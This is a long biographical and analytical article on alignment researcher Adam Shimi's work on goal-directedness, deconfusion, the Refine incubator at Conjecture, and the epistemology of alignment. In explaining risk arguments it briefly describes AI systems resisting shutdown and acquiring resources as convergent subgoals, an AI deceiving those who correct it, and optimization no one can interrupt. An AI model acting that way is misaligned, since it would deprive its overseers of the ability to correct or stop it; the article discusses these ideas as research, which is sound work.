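# Adam Shimi's move from conceptual alignment research to epistemology and advocacy

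## Shimi's early research and the field it belonged to

Adam Shimi is a researcher in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Shimi's doctorate was in the theory of distributed computing. Their first post in the *Goal-Directedness* index on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the field's writing appears, dates from 20 February 2020. They then spent about two years on theoretical research into what it means for a system to have a goal. By April 2022 Shimi was on the early staff of Conjecture, a new London company, and that year they ran Refine, its incubator for researchers. Shimi then prioritized epistemology, the study of how fields produce knowledge, and co-authored *The Compendium* (2024), which argues publicly that AI could wipe out humanity. More recently Shimi has appeared as a policy researcher at the campaign group ControlAI.

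### Conceptual research and agent foundations

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023) divides the problem into a technical question of how to encode values in a system and a normative question about the values themselves. Shimi's early work was on the technical side, although very little of it involved building anything.

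Shimi named that kind of work "conceptual alignment research" on 30 August 2021, in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*. It proceeds mainly by clarifying ideas and arguments. Applied alignment research consists of running experiments on those ideas and adapting existing fields, such as deep learning, to alignment questions. For example, a conceptual researcher works out what it would mean for a trained system to deceive its trainers and when to expect that, while an applied researcher trains a model to see whether it happens. Shimi thought the field needed both. He admitted that in moments of frustration he had called the conceptual half "real alignment research" and disowned the phrase hours later.

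The frustration came from how few people did conceptual research. By Shimi's account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did conceptual work, was pretty much the whole field around 2014. By 2021 applied research had far more people, papers and prestige. Universities teach the skills it needs, and machine learning conferences publish it. When Shimi had earlier proposed a journal for alignment, the researcher Ryan Carey answered that the big conferences were opening up and had taken about ten safety papers in the past year. But as Shimi pointed out, both of Carey's examples of work that was still very hard to publish were conceptual. This is a good argument that conceptual research was short of people and outlets, but the essay mostly takes for granted that more people would have produced more progress.

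Agent foundations, the most mathematical part of conceptual research, is the theoretical study of what agents, goals and optimization are, and is meant to apply to future AI systems. *Deconfusion*, an introductory page on the subject, describes researchers who have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable but have not yet managed to define them. In the comments under Shimi's essay, Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that this work is worth doing even though the AI systems people actually build are neural networks. MIRI's researchers had tried to sketch how one would align an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work) and had immediately run into basic puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals. Bensinger argued that people confused about decision-making are in no position to steer toward good AGI designs, just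 as someone unsure whether chess is computable at all is in no position to steer toward good designs for a chess program.

Shimi thought the necessary mathematics might be impossible or might arrive too late, and that if AGI comes out of neural networks, people must align neural networks. Bensinger partly agreed about the timing, saying that shorter AGI forecasts were the biggest reason MIRI had begun to pursue a wider range of approaches. So Shimi was working close to agent foundations, on some of the same concepts, without believing that a complete formal theory had to come first.

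### Goal-directedness

A system is goal-directed if its behaviour is well explained by its pursuing a goal. Goal-directedness matters because a standard argument about AI risk depends on it. According to that argument, a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. Researchers call these convergent subgoals. Shimi wrote in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* (2021) that without them, even an AGI would let people switch it off, and much of the danger would go away.

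That leaves open whether advanced AI has to be goal-directed. A common argument held that it does, because an agent with incoherent preferences is open to exploitation, so a very capable agent will behave as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible course of events. In December 2018 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. For a robot that twitches forever, one can write a function that gives 1 to exactly that history and 0 to every other. The robot maximizes this function perfectly, but we learn nothing about the robot from that. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disputed Shah's conclusion and held that coherence does push AI systems toward pursuing goals. Shah's counterexample is still valid as a point about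 definitions, but Shah had relied on intuition instead of defining "goal-directed".

Shimi took up the problem of defining goal-directedness. *Toying With Goal-Directedness* (2020), a series of admittedly unpolished posts, lists Shimi, Joe Collman, Michele Campolo and Sabrina Tang as the group working on it. They wanted to formalize the intuitions behind the word and find out how much goal-directedness mattered to AI safety. In *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (November 2020), Shimi argued that nearly every approach to alignment stood to gain from a better understanding of it. For instance, people who oversee a model during training could check it for long-term plans if they knew what to check for.

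In January 2021 Shimi, Campolo and Collman published a literature review that covered philosophy, psychology and neuroscience as well as alignment. They turned the recurring intuitions into five tests for any proposed definition. They meant the tests to force a discussion of each intuition, and did not endorse all five.

- Goals must form a narrower class than the set of all utility functions, or be something else entirely, such as goals framed in the system's own concepts.
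- A definition should come with a way to explain a system by its goal, and the more goal-directed the system, the better that explanation should predict compared with a mechanical one.
- A more goal-directed system should adapt better when its environment changes.
- A more goal-directed system should have goals on a longer timescale. (This one comes almost entirely from alignment researchers. Psychologists are happy to call short-term behaviour goal-directed.)
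- A goal-directed system needs only a minimum of ability to reach its goal, but its efficiency should rise with goal-directedness.

These tests are meant for definitions, but it is also useful to apply them to a machine, such as a thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" is a simple goal about the state of the world, so it meets the requirement on the class of goals. The thermostat does less well on prediction. The goal does predict its behavior, but "the switch closes when the sensor is cold" is just as short and also covers the case where somebody puts a lamp next to the sensor. The thermostat adapts to an open window by running the heating for longer, but it does not adapt to the lamp and will let the room freeze. It has essentially no timescale, since it responds only to the current reading. It meets the minimum level of ability,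 but it is not very efficient because it waits for the room to get cold before it starts heating.

So a definition that passed the tests would put the thermostat low on the scale, though perhaps not at zero. Daniel Dennett, the philosopher the review relies on most, would count it as goal-directed. His "intentional stance" means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and he applies it even to thermostats. A chess program does better on most counts. A spectator who cannot guess its next move can still predict that it will beat an amateur, and no mechanical description of similar length allows that prediction. A weak chess program also counts as trying to win, which is why the review separates goal-directedness from the ability to reach a goal.

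Shimi and his co-authors found two existing proposals promising. One makes Dennett's idea more precise: a system is goal-directed if "it maximizes this utility function" is the most efficient description of its behaviour. By this definition, Shah's twitching robot is not goal-directed, because a utility function that specifies every twitch is no simpler than a description of the twitching. But nobody had said exactly how to measure simplicity.

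The other proposal, by Vanessa Kosoy of MIRI, is fully formal. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x. A policy π (a rule for choosing actions) has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is some utility function U and some set of starting beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that scores at least as well on U satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g,

where D measures how far ζ lies from a universal set of starting beliefs ζ₀. In words, matching the system at its own goal takes a program at least g bits longer than a description of the goal and the beliefs. Now, π itself is one of the policies that score at least as well as π, so g can never exceed K(π) − K(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ). A thermostat's rule is about as short as the statement of its goal, which leaves g near zero. Shah's trick gains nothing either, since a utility function that encodes the whole behaviour is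 roughly as long as the policy. The review's authors liked the way this definition ties goal-directedness to efficiency. They also noted that it contains nothing about long-term consequences, and that it is so compressed that it needed much more study before anyone could judge it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, objected to the whole method of collecting what people seem to mean by the word. Kokotajlo thought it better to look for a definition that makes the arguments about AI risk work and, if there isn't one, conclude that the arguments are wrong. Shimi replied that proving no such definition exists looked hopeless, and bet that a formal version of the common intuitions would settle whether the arguments were right. The day after the review appeared, Shimi published a separate post against starting from the arguments.

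By August Shimi had changed their mind. "In summary, I was wrong," they wrote in *Applications*, and credited John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, with pushing the point. Starting from the uses of the concept gave constraints on its definition that intuitions did not. If convergent subgoals are what make goal-directed systems dangerous, then a system low in goal-directedness, such as a thermostat, should have no such subgoals, and one can list systems with and without them and look for what separates the two groups. The definition must also cover systems that are merely competent. Much theory used the best possible policy as a stand-in for an AI with a goal, but AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, does not play perfect Go, and nobody is about to build a system that acts perfectly in the real world. Kokotajlo had the stronger argument about where to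 start, and Shimi lost some months to the other approach. By their own account they had gone off on tangents with no way to check whether these mattered.

### Deconfusion, and formalizing too early

Shimi called this kind of work deconfusion, which means making a vague concept precise enough to work with. The term comes from MIRI's 2018 research update, quoted on LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page, in which Nate Soares, who led MIRI, described being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". The word "accidentally" is important because confused people mostly don't notice their confusion. Shimi's post urging everyone to care about goal-directedness contains an example. Shimi wrote that an agent that is part of the world cannot hold an exact model of it, because the model would have to contain itself, and so on forever. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter,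 pointed out that programs that reproduce their own complete source code are routine in computer science. Shimi agreed that the passage had conflated several different problems.

In June 2021 Shimi proposed a fuller account of deconfusion, defining it as reducing an idea to better-understood ideas *with an application in mind*. The result need not be mathematics. A list of clear examples or even a story can be enough, if it makes the idea clear enough for the purpose. Shimi had felt bad about having no research agenda, meaning an account of the problem with a programme of work that follows from it, and had instead been helping various researchers with theirs. Shimi could now describe all that work as deconfusion.

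In August 2021, Shimi wrote a post about the opposite danger, formalizing an idea too early. They were writing from experience, having published a mathematical treatment of goal-directedness that March which Wentworth showed to be ad hoc. Shimi explained that researchers with a mathematical background are uncomfortable with loose talk, so they rush to a definition, then study it and forget the idea it was supposed to capture. They may also judge the definition by its elegance or generality instead of by whether it fits the idea. Shimi's remedies included imagining that the definition has already failed and asking where, building several toy models that contradict each other, and refusing to formalize for a while. Shimi added that philosophers and social scientists probably need the reverse advice.

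One reader replied that a concept you have really deconfused should take little effort to formalize, so a failure to formalize it is a warning sign. Shimi answered that this depends on the concept's use. A concept that has to go into a program needs a formal definition, but many others don't. That seems right, but it weakens formalization as a check, because if the application decides how much precision is enough, a researcher with a vague application can stop almost anywhere. Another critic doubted that goal-directedness has a hidden exact definition at all, any more than "table" or "democracy" does.

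Others continued the work. Morgan Rogers began a project under Shimi's supervision in January 2022, with funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, and recorded their starting views in *Goal-directedness: my baseline beliefs*. Later, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defined a measure that scores a system by how well one can predict its choices by assuming it is pursuing a given utility function. This is similar to the review's test about prediction, and the paper provides algorithms for computing it. But somebody has to supply the utility function, or a family of candidates, so the question of what may count as a goal remains open. At the end of 2024, the LessWrong entry still described goal-directedness as in need of formalization.

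### Conjecture

Conjecture announced itself on 8 April 2022 as a start-up that would "scale alignment research" (Conjecture, 2022). Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it, and most of the early team came from EleutherAI, a collective that trained and released open language models. The founders chose a for-profit company with products because they thought it was the quickest way to raise money while leaving researchers free, and they kept complete control. Their investors included Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison, and Sam Bankman-Fried. The founders expected AGI to arrive soon and to come from existing machine learning methods.

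The research plan mixed applied and conceptual work. One part was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, using methods that would still work on very large ones. Another was the history and philosophy of alignment, including ideas that the field had dropped too quickly. A third treated language models as simulators of many kinds of text "as opposed to goal-directed agents". This changes Shimi's old question, because the goal might belong to a character the model simulates rather than to the model itself.

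Shimi's announced job was to manage a home for independent conceptual researchers funded from elsewhere, along with an incubator where newcomers would develop their own research directions. This closely fits the complaint in Shimi's August 2021 essay that conceptual research depended on a trickle of people who had struggled with the Alignment Forum (LessWrong's sister site for technical work) long enough to understand what was going on. Conjecture planned to open applications for the incubator, which became Refine, about a month after the launch.

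## The Refine incubator and why Shimi judged that it failed

Refine ran once, from August to October 2022. Shimi wanted it to produce more people like John Wentworth, Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger and Steve Byrnes, who had each developed their own research agenda. Within weeks of its end, Shimi wrote that it had produced none, that Conjecture planned no second cohort, and that training researchers was probably the wrong use of Shimi's time anyway.

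### The case for new agendas

In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi argued that none of the existing approaches to alignment looked like a full solution, especially if AGI came soon. Many of them might still be "productive mistakes", failures that other people can build on. If so, the field needed many different mistakes, and so many people attacking the problem from different angles. Shimi drew on the history of science, including Hasok Chang's work on electrolysis and chemical atomism, to argue that hard discoveries mostly come from many partial views of a problem, which somebody may fit together at the end.

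Shimi thought the field had so few approaches to the problem partly because of how newcomers learned it. Almost every route into conceptual research ran through an established researcher, as at SERI MATS, a programme that matches each newcomer with a mentor. Newcomers who learn this way also absorb their mentor's assumptions about what the problem consists of, which Shimi calls ontological commitments. For example, a student whose first project is to improve a utility function may never ask whether utility functions are the right thing to study.

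Newcomers also put themselves off by believing they had to know the whole literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or come from machine learning. Shimi thought none of this was necessary, because the field has more breadth than depth and a lot of good conceptual work uses only basic mathematics. People who did start alone got hardly any feedback, because even established researchers got little on the Alignment Forum and beginners usually knew nobody to ask.

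*The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, gives a different reason to expect newcomers to crowd into the same few areas. It argues that selection effects favour people who do easy things, whether or not those turn out to be the right things. This would hold even if mentors passed on no assumptions.

The obvious objection to Refine is that alignment may need people to finish and combine the approaches it already has. An approach with fifty people working on it is much more likely to be used in a real system than a newcomer's original framing. Shimi would have to reply that the existing approaches fall short even in combination, but the July essay mostly just asserts this. The historical argument is also weaker than it looks. It shows that successful sciences had many partial views, but the chemists had decades to develop theirs, and nobody recruited them for being different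 from each other.

### How Refine worked

The Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on risks from advanced AI among other things, paid for the cohort. Conjecture handled the operations, first in France for administrative reasons and then at its London offices. Participants got a stipend, travel and housing. Shimi modeled Refine on start-up incubators such as Y Combinator.

Shimi chose participants first for being "relentlessly resourceful", then for their access to unusual ideas, and only then for their understanding of alignment. The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

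There was little teaching. The participants read five posts that frame the problem in different ways, by Andrew Critch, Wentworth, Hubinger, Christiano and Nate Soares. They then spent a week on the history and philosophy of science and a week on the epistemology of alignment. For the other ten weeks, they repeated the same process. A participant proposed an idea and discussed with Shimi what it assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed. If they saw no good way to extend the idea, or if it wasn't relevant enough, the participant wrote it up and started on another. Otherwise the participant pursued any new directions the discussion had opened.

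Shimi was the only mentor, and described the role as that of a generalist who could see value and problems in almost any approach. The design relied on this to keep newcomers from inheriting an agenda, though it's doubtful how well it could. Most of the topics in the two weeks of teaching were ideas Shimi was developing at the time, and one person supplied most of the feedback afterwards. But those ideas were largely about how to do research, so they left people freer to choose what to research than an apprenticeship in somebody's agenda would.

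Shimi also worried that constant evaluation is corrosive, especially for someone whose work may show nothing for years, and so planned to evaluate participants only at selection and in the post-mortem, and otherwise just to help them. Byrnes, Kosoy, Hubinger, Wentworth and Ramana Kumar agreed to read the work of at least a few participants at the end and say whether they found it exciting.

### Zero out of five

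Conjecture's post-mortem, *What I Learned Running Refine*, came out on 24 November 2022. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still building their own bet, a fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (recruiting, training and supporting other researchers), and the fifth felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5 against the original target. He did not say which participant was which.

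Shimi was happy with much else. The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum. In the exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. Other researchers were negative, but Shimi gave the praise extra weight because the field is generally so negative.

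The zero is Shimi's own assessment of a programme that Shimi designed and taught, and the post-mortem gives no separate verdict from any of the five outside readers. There was no comparison group. Some participants had already been working in alignment before they arrived, so their understanding at the end doesn't show what Refine added. When a commenter asked whether SERI MATS or similar programmes had statistics on how many conceptual researchers they produced, Shimi didn't know of any.

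A cohort of five is also very small. If one promising candidate in twenty would find a radically new agenda within a few months of good training, a cohort that size would produce no such agenda about 77% of the time. Even if the rate were one in four, which seems wildly optimistic, it would produce none about 24% of the time. So the result rules out the hope that most people Refine selected would turn into another Christiano, but it is only weak evidence about whether the programme was any good.

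Joe Collman, who had worked with Shimi on goal-directedness, made roughly this objection in a 2024 LessWrong comment (listed under *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*). He thought it a bit harsh to count only genuinely new directions, since the hit rate should be very low even when everybody does everything right, and most successes are variations on existing approaches. If such variations count, Refine had two successes and perhaps a third on the way. The LessWrong user TsviBT replied that the test should be whether established thinkers judge that the participants are well on the way to promising new directions, because the participants are resourceful and don't shy away from the hard parts. This test suits a three-month programme better, but it is much easier to pass by impressing people.

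### Poor execution

Shimi blamed the failure on "lack of optimization", which he found in three places. Refine had advertised on effective altruism and rationalist websites and chat servers. Alignment already drew many of its people from those communities, so Refine got applicants similar to the people already in the field. To recruit a linguist or a sociologist, it would have had to go out and look for one.

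Selection was the next problem. Someone who goes straight from a programme into independent conceptual research has to want to start at once, cope with the emotional and material difficulties, generate ideas, and be able to make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants did well on these traits overall, but each was weak in at least one.

Shimi also judged the teaching too thin. It had consisted mostly of feedback and discussion of Epistemological Vigilance and Unbounded Atomic Optimization, two of Shimi's own accounts of what makes alignment hard. Shimi now thought participants should begin with a broad overview of the state of the art, explicit exercises, and a lot of practice at finding flaws in existing models of the problem. If they had understood the problem from the start, a mentor would have spent much less effort translating each idea into something relevant to alignment.

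These are sensible repairs, but they conflict with each other and with the original plan. A tour of the state of the art is how newcomers pick up the field's assumptions. A sociologist who has never heard of alignment is unlikely to be ready for independent research on it twelve weeks later, and selecting people who are ready means drawing from the same communities as before. More time could fix some of this. Collman thought the timescale was clearly too short, but added that whoever ran a much longer programme would have to meet a high standard, since it might keep good people from something more productive. So I don't think the zero resulted from a good plan carried out badly.

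### The wrong target

Shimi's other argument, which would apply even if Refine had gone well, was that a programme that creates researchers leaves the hard question of what people concretely need to do to solve alignment to the next generation. If AGI is a long way off, that may be the right move, because the effort compounds. Shimi granted that even on short timelines it might be the best move for somebody with no ideas of their own. "But I have an angle and a plan," Shimi wrote. Shimi led Conjecture's epistemology team, and the plan was that team's work on why alignment is hard and how to tackle it.

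Short timelines support this argument less than they seem to. Shimi says they aren't enough without the plan, and in July had used them as a reason for Refine, arguing that existing approaches were even less adequate if little time was left. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the plan being better than field-building. In November 2022, the evidence for that was that the angle was neglected and looked promising to Shimi and Conjecture. Shimi was comparing a finished pilot, whose faults were visible, with a project too new to have shown any.

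Shimi also said they had become suspicious of goals as instrumental as training researchers. But working out how to tackle alignment is also instrumental, since someone still has to carry out the work. The epistemology team already existed in July, so it was not a new alternative. At that time, Shimi thought its members would make good mentors for programmes like Refine, and promised that Conjecture would try other ways of producing varied conceptual research if Refine failed.

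A more modest version of the argument holds up much better. Shimi believed that they were worse at field-building than almost every field-builder they knew, and that the ideas they contributed to Refine could reach people in other ways. That is a good reason for Shimi to stop running an incubator, but not a reason for anyone else to avoid running one.

### SERI MATS and PIBBSS

Another reason Shimi gave for stopping was that other programmes had grown. SERI MATS was "doing a great job of scaling conceptual alignment research" and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas. Four months earlier, Shimi had described SERI MATS as an accelerated PhD that steered people into established agendas, and given this as a reason Refine was needed.

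A commenter on the post-mortem asked whether there was still room for a "Refine 2.0", since SERI MATS was an apprenticeship, put less emphasis on radically different agendas, and recruited almost entirely from the existing communities. Shimi answered that he and others had given the SERI MATS organizers material on productive mistakes and on how messy scientific progress has been, and that the programme was trying to give participants a broader view of the field than their own mentor's. Mainly, he didn't expect it to reach people with very different backgrounds. PIBBSS, a fellowship that aims to diversify the field, might do that, although the post-mortem says it also had trouble with the disciplines furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

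Shimi also explained that the original frustration was partly that non-Americans had no in-person programme to join, and that no programme spent much time on conceptual alignment. He said SERI MATS and PIBBSS were now fixing both problems. This is a fair answer about access, but it doesn't address the claim that mentoring itself narrows the range of ideas, which was the most distinctive part of the case for Refine.

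SERI MATS, now called MATS, continued to use mentors. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report that 63 scholars worked with 20 mentors in its fifth round. More recently, MATS has interviewed funders, labs and nonprofits about the people they need, to help training programmes prepare people better. In the 2024 discussion, Collman objected that the reply "we aren't Refine" described what MATS does without giving a reason for it. Collman didn't want MATS to become Refine, only to consider moving some of the way. This suggests that the gap the commenter asked about was still there.

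### What the participants did next

The later work of three participants is relevant to the score. Leake came closest to the original target. In *Orthogonal*, Leake announced a nonprofit of the same name for agent foundations research, with an agenda called QACI as its main project. The nonprofit's plan is to write down a formal goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and to design an AI that takes such a goal as input and acts on it. QACI is the candidate for the goal.

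Whether this counts depends on what "radically different" means. Leake placed the work within agent foundations and said that Orthogonal largely shared MIRI's view of AI risk, so it is hardly a complete break with earlier work. But Kosoy also works on the mathematics of agents, and Shimi had held Kosoy up as an example of what Refine should produce. If having one's own agenda inside an existing tradition is enough for Kosoy, it should be enough for Leake, and the score becomes at least 1 out of 5. This score only counts agendas and doesn't measure whether QACI would work.

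Gietelink Oldenziel mostly went into building the field. Timaeus, an organization that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment, listed them in its core team as responsible for strategy and outreach. Since 2024 they have posted announcements of courses, fellowships, the ILIAD conferences on alignment theory, and a planned alignment journal, an idea Shimi had once proposed. ILIAD's announcement of the 2026 conference gave an expected attendance of 150 to 200 people, with participants proposing and leading the sessions. None of this counts under Shimi's rule, but it probably does more for the variety of conceptual research than one more agenda would.

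Linsefors has spoken for AI Safety Camp, a training programme that has run every year since 2017. The camp is five years older than Refine, so little of it can be credited to Refine. Refine's influence on the others is also uncertain, because nobody knows what Leake or Gietelink Oldenziel would have done without those three months. The AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* page lists what Bricman and Chin wrote in connection with the programme, including Bricman's proposal for tying an AI's internal representations to human ones and Chin's post "I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time".

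### AFFINE, a later attempt

In 2026 a programme called AFFINE ran a month-long seminar with a very similar aim. Its organizers think that the field has yet to state its core problems properly, and that newcomers accept an existing frame too early because funding and status reward work that looks productive within months. They also argue that people will matter most in finding the right questions, because AI systems are now very good at well-specified technical problems. Shimi couldn't have made that argument in 2022.

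Thirty people took part in AFFINE, most with a scientific or technical background. There were nineteen mentors, among them Kosoy and Linsefors, but participants learned mostly from each other. They used an app to mark the topics they were willing to explain, and others could book a session. This avoids Refine's dependence on a single generalist. The organizers give much the same reason as Shimi did, that good mentors are scarce and that following one doesn't teach people to find their own way.

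The larger difference is that AFFINE asked for no output. At first the participants didn't believe this and tried to guess what the organizers wanted. It helped to tell them outright that they were there to work on ambitious theory rather than anything they could make much headway on in a month. In the survey, they rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10, and how strongly they would recommend it at 9.1. Refine's participants were enthusiastic too, but Shimi still scored the incubator at zero, so ratings like these are weak evidence of whether anyone will find a new approach.

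AFFINE's organizers also listed their mistakes. They had scheduled too much and hadn't made the mission clear. Next time they want to begin with the hard problems and where existing models fall short, which is close to what Shimi recommended after Refine. AFFINE plans another seminar as early as the end of 2026, along with a fellowship for longer-term thinking, which would give people the time that Refine didn't.

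## Epistemology as a way to make progress on alignment, and the later study of methods

By early 2022, about half a year before the Refine incubator's first participants arrived, Shimi had already spent some six months writing about how alignment researchers come to know things. *Epistemic Cookbook for Alignment* collects five of those posts, most of which examine how a particular result or research programme produces knowledge. When Shimi gave up field-building in November 2022, they returned to this earlier work.

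### Two months of training

In early 2022 Shimi announced that they would spend all their research time for the next two months becoming a better epistemologist. They had been miserable for weeks. They saw problems everywhere in alignment that better tools for reasoning about research could fix, but they spent so much time on those problems that they had none left to learn or build the tools. Several friends in the field convinced them to stop working on the problems and train.

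Shimi trained by reading, with a reading list that ranged from philosophy of science to evolutionary biology and the principles of animation. To avoid reading at random, they wrote a list of what the reading should help with. It included deconfusion and designing experiments on current models that reveal something about AGI, which some researchers had done but nobody knew how to do reliably. Shimi also wanted to learn how to get more evidence out of known facts, as Einstein did when he reached general relativity largely by studying the form of the known laws of physics. The list also included mistakes that lead somewhere interesting, historical and social change, and a better description of alignment than Thomas Kuhn's idea of a scientific paradigm.

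Shimi meant to publish several posts a week. *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist*, the index to the series, lists seven, including the announcement. One is about an analogy that helped start thermodynamics, and another about alternatives to passively testing hypotheses. Shimi's move to Conjecture that spring may be why there weren't more.

A commenter on the announcement was mildly sceptical about switching from thinking about alignment to thinking about how to think about it, and recalled a joke attributed to Richard Feynman that scientists need philosophy of science about as much as birds need ornithology. The joke is a better objection in physics than in alignment, because experiments will expose a physicist's mistakes even if the physicist has a silly theory of how science works.

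### Why trial and error may not be enough

Shimi's best argument for epistemology was that alignment researchers can't fully rely on experiments. The first *Cookbook* essay compared alignment to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Scientists check their models against the world, and engineers try something, see how it fails and fix it. But nobody can test a model of AGI on an AGI before one exists, and the first failure might be too dangerous to learn from. Shimi concluded that science and engineering can still help but lose their usual guarantees. An experiment on a language model provides evidence about that model, and somebody has to argue separately that the result carries over to AGI.

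Researchers therefore use a mixture of less familiar ways to gain knowledge, often without saying which. Shimi's example was the argument about convergent subgoals. Alex Turner and colleagues had proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, an optimal agent has reasons to seek power under most variants of any goal, where the variants are made by shuffling which outcomes earn which reward. They did not prove that every goal gives an agent such reasons, or that people will choose one that does.

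Shimi compared the theorem to a result about the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving optimization problems. The algorithm runs fast in practice, although certain inputs make it take exponentially long. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that the bad inputs are so isolated that a little random noise turns them into easy ones. Goals without convergent subgoals exist but are similarly isolated, so a small error in specifying one is likely to produce a dangerous goal instead.

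This framing makes the argument easier to attack. Turner's theorem counts goals, but nobody picks a goal at random from all its variants, so training might produce the safe ones far more often than the count suggests. A good critic could have found that gap without the comparison to the simplex algorithm, but the comparison makes it easier to find.

The premise that researchers have nothing to experiment on has also weakened since Shimi wrote, because the available systems are far more capable. Researchers still don't know whether a result on today's systems will hold for much stronger ones.

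### Six assumptions and one abstraction

At Conjecture, Shimi turned this general worry into a checklist. Shimi's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022) borrows its title phrase from the French sociologists Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron, who had it from the philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard. It means constantly bringing one's hidden assumptions into the open. A sociologist who asks children to sort their games into three ready-made categories, and then treats the sorting as proof that the categories are real, has failed at it. Shimi listed six assumptions that work in most fields and may not hold in alignment:

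- The problem has known limits. A bridge designer can estimate the heaviest load, but nobody knows how much an AI will be able to change the world.
- Researchers have direct access to what they study.
- They can fail and try again. Parts of the Apollo rockets broke all the time, and engineers kept testing and fixing them. A powerful AI with the wrong goal might not allow a second attempt.
- The future looks like an average of what the system might do now. Strong optimization makes outcomes likely that today seem too improbable to consider.
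- Researchers can study the phenomenon apart from its surroundings. Attackers on computer systems can exploit a processor's power consumption, which the formal description of the system usually leaves out, and an AI could exploit such details too.
- The system responds to a push in a straightforward way. A cancer may adapt to a drug by switching to another signalling pathway, and an AI may respond to correction by deceiving the people who correct it.

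Shimi asked researchers to notice when their work depends on one of these assumptions and then defend it or do without it. For example, someone whose safety method works only up to some level of AI capability should show that AI will stay below that level, find a way to keep it there, or treat the method as a step towards one without the limit. Shimi said readers were free to argue that an assumption holds. In an appendix, Conjecture said it expected all six to fail by default.

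The list is useful, but the six items are less independent than they look. Most of the reasons for doubt come from the same idea, that AI will apply very strong optimization to the world. Shimi pointed out some of the connections. Without a limit on what an AI can do, nobody can limit the damage from a failed first attempt, and if a first attempt might be fatal, researchers can't wait for direct access. Showing that early systems will be too weak to do irreparable harm would therefore answer several items at once.

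*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives a reason to doubt trial and error that this reply doesn't answer, and applies it to weak systems as well as strong ones. Training a model on human ratings selects for mistakes that people systematically overlook. The remaining problems become harder to see, and those that people can't see don't get fixed.

In July 2022 Shimi tried to sum up the common core of the danger as "unbounded atomic optimization". Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022) defines optimization as pushing the physical world into a target set of states. "Unbounded" means that nobody knows how much optimization to expect, and "atomic", a term from Shimi's old field of distributed computing, means that nobody can interrupt it in practice. An AI might be impossible to interrupt because it improves itself and acts too fast, or because stopping it would take worldwide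 coordination, as in the scenarios of Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch.

Shimi was frustrated by people who dismissed AI risk because they found one scenario, usually the fast one, implausible. If several scenarios all involve unbounded atomic optimization, then unbounded atomic optimization is at least as probable as the likeliest of them. Under this abstraction, a sceptic has to explain why nothing of this kind will happen, and an alignment researcher has to consider whether their method would still work if it did.

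It can also show how a modest goal becomes dangerous. Suppose someone wants an AI to keep American production at 20 billion paperclips a year, about twice Shimi's figure for current production. The AI doesn't need to take over the planet to reach that number. But if it must do so reliably and never fall short afterwards, it will put any spare effort into making success more certain, including by controlling everything that might disturb the factories.

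Shimi acknowledged that the abstraction mostly assumes the problem is hard. Some people expect AI to improve slowly enough for humans to adapt between versions, and Shimi thought this looked like wishful thinking. That dismissal is too hasty, because the two sides mostly disagree about whether people will be able to interrupt. Shimi's argument for "unbounded" is also weak, because it relies on humanity getting steadily better at shaping the world, which supports a large and unknown limit rather than no limit.

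### Mistakes worth making

Shimi based Refine on the idea of productive mistakes, which comes from Shimi's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022). Shimi took the phrase from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who admired his friend Yutaka Taniyama's gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". Andrew Wiles later proved Fermat's Last Theorem through their joint conjecture. Copernicus's astronomy, which at first predicted the sky less well than Ptolemy's, is a similar case.

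In practice, this means looking for what others could build on in a flawed proposal, as well as what is wrong with it. Shimi did this for seven research agendas. For instance, Shimi worried that Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents didn't deal with inferring human values and was too general to share easily, but also expected it to help with agents that reason about themselves or whose models can't contain the world they live in.

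One commenter on Conjecture's copy of the essay agreed with most of this but suspected that plenty of ideas that looked like garbage really were garbage, and asked whether the good ones had shared any quality that people could have recognized at the time. Shimi's history doesn't answer this, because it consists of ideas that worked out. Another objection was that a bad idea in the history of science could turn out to be useful for anything, whereas alignment needs ideas useful for alignment.

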